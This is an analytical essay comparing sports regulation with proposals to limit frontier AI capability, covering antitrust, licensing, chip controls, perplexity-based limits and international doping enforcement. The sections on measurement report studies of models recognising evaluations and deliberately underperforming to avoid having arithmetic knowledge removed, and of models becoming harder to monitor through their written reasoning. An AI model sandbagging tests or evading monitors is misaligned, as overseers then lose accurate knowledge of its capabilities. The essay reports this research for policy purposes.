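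In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the NCAA argued that the 1984 decision had approved its limits on what colleges may give their athletes. The Court unanimously rejected that reading and upheld an order lifting the limits on benefits related to education, such as scholarships for graduate study. It also rejected the NCAA's argument that its rules deserved more lenient treatment because they served social aims as well as commercial ones.

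The European Union's Court of Justice ruled on sports governing bodies' power to exclude competitors in two judgments on 21 December 2023. Twelve football clubs had announced a breakaway Super League in April 2021, and FIFA and UEFA, the world and European governing bodies, had threatened to exclude the clubs and players who took part. The Court accepted that a governing body may require new competitions to seek its approval. But FIFA and UEFA also run their own competitions, which gave them an interest in refusing approval to rivals, and the Court held that their power was unlawful without transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate criteria.

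The other judgment concerned the International Skating Union, whose rules had allowed it to ban skaters for life for racing in events it had not authorised. Two Dutch speed skaters complained, and the Court upheld the European Commission's finding that the rules broke competition law. The FIA had faced a similar objection much earlier. It ended a Commission investigation in 2001 by agreeing to limit itself to regulating motor sport and leave the commercial side of Formula One to others.

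### Could AI companies use the same defence?

The defence that worked for sport in 1984 does not fit AI well. Football cannot exist until the teams agree on rules, whereas OpenAI can train and sell a model without Google's agreement. Lawyers for the companies might claim that the real product is AI the public can trust, which no company can supply alone because one company's disaster would discredit them all. The NCAA has argued similarly that spectators value amateur sport as something distinct. The trust argument might justify common safety tests, but it would be harder to use for an agreement to produce less, because a pause in AI development would leave the public with fewer new models, whereas a helmet rule does not reduce the number of games.

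A pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Lawfare) that a court could therefore treat it as a limit on output and condemn it *per se*. He doubts that safety would count as a justification even under the rule of reason. In 1978, when an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

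The companies' legal risk depends on the design, which Felstead illustrates with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until someone had investigated and reduced the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A contract between the companies to stop would be very risky. In an intermediate version, each company would contract separately with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. This version is easier to defend than a contract between the companies, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

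Commitments, notices, checks and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove an unlawful agreement. A purely voluntary step such as Anthropic's 14-day waiting period avoids this legal problem, but it binds no other company.

Felstead allows that a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies than it was to the engineers, because the possible harms from AI are catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company's chief lawyer has to think about the years of litigation before any such ruling. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal authorities choose not to.

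European law is, if anything, more explicit. The treaty article on cartels prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which comes close to describing a capability cap. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. AI companies would say that their agreement was meant to make AI safer, whereas the carmakers' agreement made cars dirtier than they could have been. The treaty does allow exemptions for agreements that benefit consumers, but no cautious company would want to be the first to test whether a capability cap qualifies.

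The antitrust concern has substance, because a slowdown that the leading companies negotiate among themselves may preserve their ranking. The political scientist Dave Karpf stresses this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a reply to Amodei. He accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse but points out that Anthropic was winning the race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. An article in ProMarket, a publication about competition policy, raised a similar worry that a defensive coalition of companies formed around Anthropic's model Claude Mythos might become a front for an illegal cartel.

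### Making an agreement lawful

This legal risk underlies Amodei's remark that some forms of coordination between companies will need government support. An earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), set out several forms this support could take.

Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act already keeps courts from automatically condemning joint research and limits plaintiffs to recovering their actual losses, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would add an exception for restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, provided that they are transparent, temporary and open to review. Congress could also follow the example of a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. A similar exemption for AI would let a company tell its rivals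 that a model had failed a test, but it would not by itself let them all agree to stop.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act without Congress by issuing new guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies withdrew the old guidelines in December 2024 and have since asked for comments on a replacement. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to give its view of a proposed agreement in a "business review" letter, which the ProMarket article recommends too. Guidelines and letters indicate how federal officials intend to act, but they do not stop anyone else from suing.

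A statute that ordered developers to stop at a specified level of capability would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that antitrust law does not forbid joint lobbying, even for a law that would restrain trade. AI companies may therefore lobby together for a cap, even though agreeing to one among themselves would be legally risky. Amodei's November essay outlines legislation of this kind, which would include speed limits intended to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

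### The White House Accord

The closest that American developers have come to a common set of rules is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The name reflects an order of the same day that told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

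The text fits on one page and provides for four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including the danger that a model breaks into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

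The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted no limit on how capable their models may become or how fast they may improve, and the Accord creates no new legal requirement. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

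A signatory that ignored the Accord would lose some reputation and perhaps the president's goodwill, which may be worth a good deal in this administration. But goodwill is a poor substitute for a rule, since a company could keep it by other means or lose it for unrelated reasons. Microsoft, the French company Mistral and every Chinese developer are outside the Accord. So are most developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone can download and run. Meta and Nvidia have released such models and did sign, but their signatures do not bind the people who download them.

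If the signatories began to agree on limits at their regular meetings, the president's approval would not protect them from antitrust law either. In the 1930s American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that officials could not grant an immunity that Congress had not provided. The AI companies can discuss testing methods with little legal risk, but a pact to delay their next models would need stronger legal protection than the president's approval.

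### Permission to release a model

The US government has also shown that it can keep a model off the market. In an executive order on 2 June 2026, Trump set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models before release and expressly said the order was not intended to create a licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public until 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The government approved a broad release in July.

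In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress tells this history and argues that the steps together amount to a licence, though none of them does so alone. The Foundation for American Innovation, which has different politics and is generally friendlier to the technology industry, agrees. Its post *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an involuntary system of prior approval. An article on the order in Just Security, a law and policy site, adds that companies often accept voluntary rules out of self-interest, and recommends looking at what both the industry and the White House gain.

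This is the closest existing equivalent to the FIA's control over entry. The government can deny the largest companies access to their customers, and the companies have shown they will comply. But it differs from the FIA's control in two ways that matter for a capability cap.

Secrecy is one way the US government's AI framework differs from the rules of a sport. A racing team can read the technical regulations before it builds a car. The administration completed its AI framework in August but declined to publish it, which made smaller developers unhappy (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). In September a coalition of advocates asked the president to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). By October outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who had seen it (Conner, *The Many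 Open Questions*, Lawfare, 2026). A sports federation with such a framework would fail the European standard for sporting bodies, which calls for transparent and objective criteria, but that standard does not apply to the US government.

Secrecy also makes abuse easier. In his longer article for the Center for American Progress, Conner imagines a president who gives one political party early access to a new model before an election, or who delays one company's model to help a competitor he has invested in. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and thinks the government may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. But he wants Congress to grant that power openly, with a right to appeal to the courts.

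The other difference is that the government has been controlling release. A company barred from selling a model can still use it internally, including to develop the next one, unless another rule forbids it. If the danger is recursive self-improvement, a licence required only for release comes too late.

Open-weight models are even harder to control this way. A developer cannot withdraw weights once it has published them, and Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. A government could try to prevent publication, but in the United States a series of Supreme Court rulings has left only a narrow path for federal regulation, according to Thorlin (2026) in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*. A foreign developer may publish its weights without seeking US approval.

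### A self-regulatory organisation

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) resembles a sports league with a government behind it. Almost every American brokerage firm must belong to this private body, which writes rules, inspects its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules and hears appeals. Because Congress built the system into law, rival firms can agree on standards of conduct through FINRA without breaking antitrust law.

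In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026), a law student at Harvard, proposes copying this arrangement. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds, for example of compute or revenue, to join a self-regulatory organisation. He would build the organisation from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that included every major American developer except xAI when he wrote in April 2026. Minor rule changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, though the agency could reverse them. The agency would decide within months whether to approve larger changes. If a member released a dangerous model without completing the required tests, the organisation could suspend the model, fine the company or, in an extreme case, stop it from operating.

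Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something similar in the summer of 2026. Under his proposal, reviews before release would be voluntary at first and might later become a condition of market access, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Amodei wanted a federal agency, modeled on the one that certifies aircraft, that could block releases from the start.

Thomas's design would give AI most of what Formula One has and AI lacks, because developers would have to join the body he proposes and expulsion would hurt them. The body could also enforce a capability cap, though he does not propose one. Even without a cap, his minimum testing periods would slow releases a little. Creating the body would require an act of Congress, as would the statutory pause.

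Having few members would make an AI body weaker, as Thomas partly recognises. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can expel one without disrupting the markets. An AI body might have a dozen members, each with a seat on the board. Expelling one of the largest would disrupt millions of customers, and several acting together could threaten the regulator, much as the eight Formula One teams threatened the FIA with a rival championship. If the law required membership, the developers could not leave to form a rival body, but they could lobby to change the law. Thomas would counter their influence with independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to overrule the organisation. He also notes that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000.

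Members might also write rules that burden outsiders more than themselves. Thomas plays this down because frontier models already cost billions of dollars and compliance would add little. That is a fair answer for a new company trying to build a frontier model, but it is less convincing for the start-ups and open-source developers that Axios mentions, which have far fewer lawyers and government contacts than Google. Thomas's thresholds would exempt the smallest of them, but the limit would then not apply to any company below the thresholds, however capable its models became. Better training methods could make those exempt models more capable every year.

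### Altman's international forum

In the Financial Times, Altman proposed an American-led international forum, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify companies, countries and safety standards. According to Axios, companies and countries that complied would get access to frontier models and markets.

His forum would apply the FIA's method to countries. A government that wanted the best American models for its hospitals and businesses would have to accept the forum's standards, and might then require its own developers to meet them. The method works as long as no alternative is nearly as good. A country that can download an adequate open-weight model loses less by refusing, and each model the forum withheld would give it another reason to use the alternative. The Enhanced Games put World Aquatics in the same position by offering swimmers money. China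 would need a certificate least, because it has frontier developers of its own.

The forum would also have to restrain the United States and its AI companies, which supply the forum's leverage. A threat to cut off access to American models would not deter the companies that make them. The United States would have to limit its own developers by domestic law, and other members would want some assurance that it was doing so. Altman's plan is therefore better suited to extending a limit to other countries than to creating one in the United States.

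### Control over chips

The last candidate is the chip supply chain, which has no rulebook and was not designed to limit AI developers. Frontier developers need very large numbers of advanced chips, and few companies can make them. Felstead cites descriptions of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company as having a "near monopoly" over advanced chips, and of the Dutch company ASML as having a "near-total monopoly" over the machines that print them. Formula One's tyres are a distant parallel. Pirelli has been the only supplier since 2011, so a change to its tyres affects every car.

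A developer needs chips to train a model, whether it plans to sell the model, keep it secret or publish the weights. Control over chips could therefore slow an open-weight developer that no release licence would cover, or a company that intended to use its best models only internally.

Chipmakers are unlikely to ration chips for safety's sake, because they earn their money by selling them. They would also face antitrust problems if they agreed among themselves to refuse certain customers. The authority would have to come from governments, mainly those of the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Amodei wants it to keep doing so. But these controls exclude some competitors and leave the others free to go as fast as they can. To cap the competition, governments would have to ration chips to American companies as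 well, and none of the three does that.

Restricting the supply of chips is also an imprecise way to limit AI capability. A developer can use the same chip to answer a customer's question or to train a more capable model, so a limit on supply would restrict both unless somebody checked how each company divided its compute. Better methods let developers do more with the chips they have. A government can also only withhold chips that nobody has bought yet. The hundreds of thousands already in a large developer's data centres would keep working for years after deliveries stopped.

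## Can AI capability be measured as reliably as sporting performance?

A government that could withhold chips or block a release would still need to know when a developer had exceeded a limit. Sports officials can often check whether a competitor has broken a limit in an afternoon. After George Russell won the Belgian Grand Prix in July 2024, officials drained the fuel from his Mercedes and found that the car weighed 1.5 kilograms less than the 798-kilogram minimum. They disqualified him, and the team did not dispute the reading.

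Racing also happens in public, on one track and against one clock. Everybody sees who finished first, and a gap of half a second means the same thing to both teams. The car is a physical object, so officials can impound it before the mechanics can alter it, then measure any part the rules mention. Even so, a measurement can depend on how officials take it, as Formula One found in 2026.

### An engine that passes when cold

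Formula 1's engine rules for 2026 lowered the maximum compression ratio from 18:1 to 16:1. The ratio is the volume inside a cylinder when the piston is at the bottom of its stroke divided by the volume when it is at the top. A higher ratio gets more power from the same fuel. Each piston sweeps about 267 cubic centimetres, so the space left above it is 17.8 cubic centimetres at 16:1 and 15.7 at 18:1, a difference of less than half a teaspoon.

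The rules required officials to measure the ratio at ambient temperature. Over the winter, rival manufacturers came to believe that the Mercedes engine met the limit when cold but exceeded it on the track, because its parts expanded with heat. They could cite a general rule that a car must comply with the regulations at all times during a competition, while Mercedes could cite the words "ambient temperature". Mercedes team principal Toto Wolff said the trick added two or three horsepower, but rivals feared it saved several tenths of a second per lap.

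At the end of February 2026 the FIA announced a compromise. From 1 June officials would measure the compression ratio both cold and at 130°C, and from 2027 only at 130°C. The limit stayed at 16:1. An unmodified engine that was legal in March could therefore become illegal in June. From 2027 an engine may exceed 16:1 when cold as long as it complies when hot.

In December 2023, golf's governing bodies announced that they would make their distance limit for balls stricter by changing a test condition. They would test balls at a swing speed of 125 miles per hour instead of 120 and keep the maximum distance the same. Many balls that passed the old test would fail the new one.

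### Speed kept in reserve

Performance is harder to measure when a competitor gains by looking slow. Endurance races for sports cars involve very different cars, so the organisers add weight to the faster ones or reduce their power, which is called balance of performance. A manufacturer that shows its full speed too early may start the main race with a handicap.

In January 2016, Lamborghini's cars went much faster in the 24-hour race at Daytona than they had beforehand. The American series IMSA fined the company and took away its manufacturer's points. At Le Mans later that year, Ford dominated qualifying in its class after looking slower earlier in the season. The organisers reduced its engines' boost pressure and added 10 kilograms to each car, but Ford still won the class.

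IMSA could catch Lamborghini hiding its cars' speed because a racing team benefits from hidden speed only if it eventually uses it in public. AI developers currently have good reason to show how capable their models are, since high scores attract customers and investors. But under a capability cap, a developer close to the limit would have a reason to understate its models' capability, and it could keep benefiting from the hidden capability inside the company without revealing it.

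### What counts as the model's capability?

A test of the models on sale may miss the most capable ones, because a company can keep those for its own use. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's public chart of its progress, which includes an unreleased internal model. But OpenAI chose to include that model and supplied the figure itself.

An evaluator who has the model still has to decide how to run it. Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, distinguishes three sources of a model's performance: pretraining, further training and the "harness", the software around the model. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a vast amount of text, gives it knowledge. Further training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge to a task. The same model can therefore do well or badly on a test depending on its instructions,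 its tools and how long it may work on an answer. If somebody later finds a better harness, a model that tested well below a cap may turn out to be over it, whereas finding a better way to drive a racing car doesn't change the car's weight.

Many evaluators, including the research group Epoch AI, combine results from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into a single score. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in late 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152. But the margins of error overlapped, running from 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 149.0 to 157.0 for GPT-5.2. Google would have exceeded a cap of 153 and OpenAI would not, even though the scores do not establish which model was more capable. Epoch also had to choose a setting for GPT-5.2. It used "xhigh", which gives the model more time to reason, and a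 lower setting might have produced a lower score.

An index may also hide differences that matter in practice. Two companies' models could tie on it even though experts who grade the models' work on real tasks find one much better. Other experts, using different tasks, might find a smaller gap or prefer the other model.

A regulator would have to choose between the two measures. A cap on the index would treat the companies alike, but a cap on the graded work would first stop the company with the better model. Each company would have a reason to argue for the measure that made its own model look less capable.

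### Tests that a model can recognise

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. American regulators exposed this in 2015. An AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, even if its developer didn't plan for it to do so.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested how well models could sort 1,000 records of conversations and tasks into tests and real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would identify the test correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Those models are now old, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of tests as they improve.

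A model's recognising a test distorts a measurement of its capability only if the model also performs worse as a result. Meinke and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, showed that this can happen. They gave models an arithmetic test along with documents about what the developers would do with the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of the questions correctly when the documents made a high score desirable, but 34% when they implied that a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove the model's knowledge of arithmetic. The set-up was artificial, but a capability cap would similarly attach an unwelcome consequence to a high score. Evaluators can look for hidden ability by training the model further on the task, but they need the developer's cooperation.

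### Perplexity as a common clock

Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, asks developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text. This is closer to golf's test of the ball. Pachocki argues that a model's intelligence comes from the simpler process of training it to predict a very large body of data, and that most AI techniques only harness that intelligence. If so, perplexity might track general capability even when nobody knows which skills to test for.

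Evaluators measure perplexity on the base model, after pretraining and before any further training. They need no instructions, tools or harness, and they read the model's probabilities directly, which probably leaves the model little room to underperform on purpose. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the measure has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

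A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". At each step, the evaluator records the probability the model gave the token that came next. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gave 0.2 to "really", 0.5 to "like" and 0.1 to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30. Their average, 1.54, is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the pretraining loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, or about 4.6. The model is therefore as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 4.6 equally likely options. A better model might give the same tokens 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, for a log-perplexity of 1.07 and a perplexity of about 2.9.

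Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8. At 0.99, the model gives the correct token a typical probability (geometric mean) of 37%, and at 0.8, 45%. These log-perplexities are low because the test text is computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose.

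### The window and the milestone

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He extrapolated this range from recent progress. It corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means that predicting the next token is about as uncertain as a coin toss. The number 2 has no special significance, because the same models would score differently on another test text. Pachocki does not say that the first limit should be set in this range and, as Stanciuc points out, he gives neither a level nor a starting date for that limit.

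OpenAI could reach the window soon. Log-perplexity in OpenAI's figures fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would take four and a half years at the older rate but less than eight months at the newer one. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small.

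Under the proposal, developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Each limit would hold until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Sam Altman backed the proposal and called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

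He chose that example because better prediction seems to make written reasoning less informative. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI report that models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, can solve more problems without writing down any reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports that, in its own tests, several of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening.

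Sport has no obvious equivalent of this arrangement. Pachocki's limit would rise as monitoring tools improved, whereas golf's limit on the ball does not rise when officials get better at inspecting balls. Somebody would therefore have to judge both the model and the tools used to monitor it. In a comment on the proposal on the forum LessWrong, Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue. A new kind of monitor might work well in tests and still miss the behaviour it was built to catch.

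Pachocki himself raised four difficulties with perplexity, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, published by the AI Futures Project:

1. Developers' figures are hard to compare with one another.
2. Perplexity is remote from tests that people can act on. A log-perplexity of 0.75 does not tell anyone whether a model can break into a bank's computers.
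3. The measure leaves out advances made after pretraining.
4. Nobody knows its floor. Some text is unpredictable however good the model is, so it is unclear how much further the figure can fall.

Larsen and colleagues think the remoteness and the unknown floor mainly make it hard to decide when to apply a limit, which does not worry them much because they believe AI should slow down now. A regulator who wanted to use evidence to set the level of the limit would have more trouble. Veličković (2026), of Google DeepMind, also warns against blindly trusting perplexity to choose between two models, because the model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate.

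### Different tokens, different scores

Within hours of Pachocki's post, David Manheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, split text into tokens differently. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word. Shorter tokens are easier to predict; for example, the end of a long word is usually easy to predict from its beginning. Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to a limit on perplexity per token than they were.

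Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes the problem. In this invented example, two models read the same 1,000 characters of code.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 320 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Total for the text (tokens × log-perplexity) | 200 | 208 |
| Log-perplexity per character (total ÷ 1,000) | 0.200 | 0.208 |

Model B looks much better per token but is slightly worse at predicting the text. A limit of 0.70 per token would stop Model B and leave Model A free to improve. If the limit is meant for tokens of Model A's length, the fair limit is 0.70 × 250 ÷ 1,000, or 0.175 per character. That is about 0.55 per token for Model B, whose tokens are shorter. Both models are still above this limit, so neither has broken it.

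*The weighted perplexity benchmark*, which proposes a way to compare models that use different tokens, found that adjusting for the tokens changed scores by between zero and more than 20%. OpenAI's staff replied to Manheim that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. Manheim accepted that Pachocki's wording allowed for one, but complained that a good-faith proposal should not leave competitors to explain why a rule is unfair to them. The FIA also had to explain which temperature it meant, and its choice decided whether Mercedes could race its engine.

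Measuring loss per character does not make developers' results fully comparable, because the developers also use different texts. OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in reply on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) explains that each company used its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. Lap times that two teams recorded on their own private test tracks would be similarly hard to compare.

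A common text should be possible, but it would have to be new or secret, because a model predicts text more easily if it has already seen it in training. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could put one together fairly easily. Vladimir Ivanov's study of open-weight models, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, provides some evidence for this. He used text newer than any of the models' training data, and his main result hardly changed whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or a mixture of other material.

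### Progress that perplexity does not show

Omitting later training is a more serious problem. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to a good result. Lorica writes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes the difference largely to reinforcement learning. Ranking models by perplexity can even put them in the wrong order. A table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, shows GPT-4.5 with a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137.

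Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training done after pretraining. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity, they would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but might have lost little of the progress that led to GPT-5.2. The same agreement would have a much greater effect today, because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

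Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit would fail to prevent. He analyzed how the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, depended on perplexity and release date, using Epoch's index. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3. By that estimate, progress would continue at about 52% of its former speed if perplexity stopped falling, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%.

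Ivanov is unsure whether his result applies to the leading companies' models, or would hold under a limit. If developers could no longer improve pretraining, they would put more money and people into everything else, so the remaining progress might well exceed his estimate. Progress might also end sooner, if later training depends on a steady supply of better base models.

A shift towards reinforcement learning might also make models more dangerous, a concern Kaplan raises. Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, meaning that it can produce a model that behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Pachocki and colleagues found that it can also increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning, which would make that reasoning a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour. Limiting only perplexity could therefore weaken the monitoring that the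 limit is supposed to give people time to improve. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could cover this problem, but he has not said what those measurements would be.

Kaplan wants to follow several measures. Oaoage lists general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share its data with OpenAI and others. Several measures give a fuller picture than one, but they are harder to turn into a rule. If a model passes on two and fails on the third, somebody has to decide which result counts, and the developer has a stake in that decision.

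### An incomplete limit

Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which no developer trains a model with lower perplexity than today's for at least the next few months. They raise several objections beyond his four caveats. They warn that a company could game the measure, so a limit would depend on good faith or competent auditors. Better training methods would also accumulate unused under the limit, creating an overhang. And they think today's base models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even more capable models despite the limit.

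They would still support the limit. It would slow development somewhat, which is worthwhile unless the faster progress that might follow does more harm than the extra time does good. They think a numerical limit is harder to game than a company's promise to write a convincing safety case, and they expect people to notice the most blatant abuses and amend the standard. They consider the limit incomplete because it leaves out later training, but harmful only if developers and governments treat it as a substitute for better measures. They think that risk is probably smaller than the benefit of having any real standard to build on.

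Their argument is reasonable as long as the limit remains provisional. The FIA also started with an imperfect test and corrected it within months, but it could inspect the engines and had the authority to change the rule. Pachocki names nobody to inspect the models or revise the limit. Larsen and colleagues make their support conditional on a reasonable third party judging compliance. That party would need a secret text, every developer's base models, including those used only by the developer's own staff, and enough access to the training methods to know that no developer had left a model out.

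## What happens to a limit when the competitors are rival states?

A perplexity limit needs an outside judge, who would have to inspect Chinese companies as well as American ones. International sport has inspected athletes from rival states for decades. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the rules on drugs for nearly every Olympic sport, but leaves most of the testing to national agencies and laboratories around the world. A government that badly wants medals can therefore interfere with the tests on its own athletes.

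### States that test their own athletes

Russia did this on a large scale. In 2016 Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, investigated for WADA and described a scheme that had run since at least 2011. When the Moscow laboratory found a banned drug in a Russian athlete's sample, it told the sports ministry, and a deputy minister decided whether to save the athlete. If he did, the laboratory reported the sample as clean. Foreign experts were working in the laboratory at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, so staff passed samples through a hole in the wall at night. Security service officers had worked out how to open the supposedly tamper-proof bottles, and the urine was replaced with clean urine that the athletes had provided months earlier. McLaren concluded that the cover-up had involved or benefited more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports.

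WADA later demanded the Moscow laboratory's data, which Russia handed over in January 2019. Investigators found that somebody had deleted and altered parts of it first. That December WADA banned Russia from the Olympics and world championships for four years. In December 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport accepted that the tampering had happened but halved the ban. Individual Russians could still compete if they met certain conditions. More than 300 went to the Tokyo Olympics in 2021 under the initials of their Olympic committee, and won 71 medals.

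China's case is less clear. Early in 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug. The Chinese anti-doping agency argued that a kitchen at the team hotel could have contaminated all of them, and WADA accepted this, according to The Express Tribune's *US withholds $3.6m payment to WADA* (2025). The public learned of the tests only in 2024. The law firm Steptoe's *US tensions with WADA continue against an Olympic backdrop* adds that WADA had not told even its own executive board.

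WADA pointed out that several swimmers' results had changed from negative to positive within hours, which it thought incompatible with deliberate doping. The US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) disagreed in its *Response to WADA's Flawed FAQ Document*. It replied that when the last of a drug is leaving the body, the amount is so close to the limit of detection that a result can depend on how much water the athlete has drunk. A Swiss prosecutor whom WADA appointed to review the case found WADA's decision reasonable. But the evidence from the kitchen came from Chinese officials, and foreign investigators could not go back and collect their own.

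The United States responded by withholding money. The International Olympic Committee pays half of WADA's budget, and governments pay the other half in return for half the seats on its main committees. KSTP's *Squabble grows as US government holds back 2024 funding* reports that the United States contributes more than any other government, and that it first considered attaching conditions to its contribution because it was unhappy with how WADA had handled Russia. The Biden administration did not pay the $3.6 million due for 2024, so American officials lost their places on WADA's board and executive committee. The Trump administration also withheld the 2025 dues.

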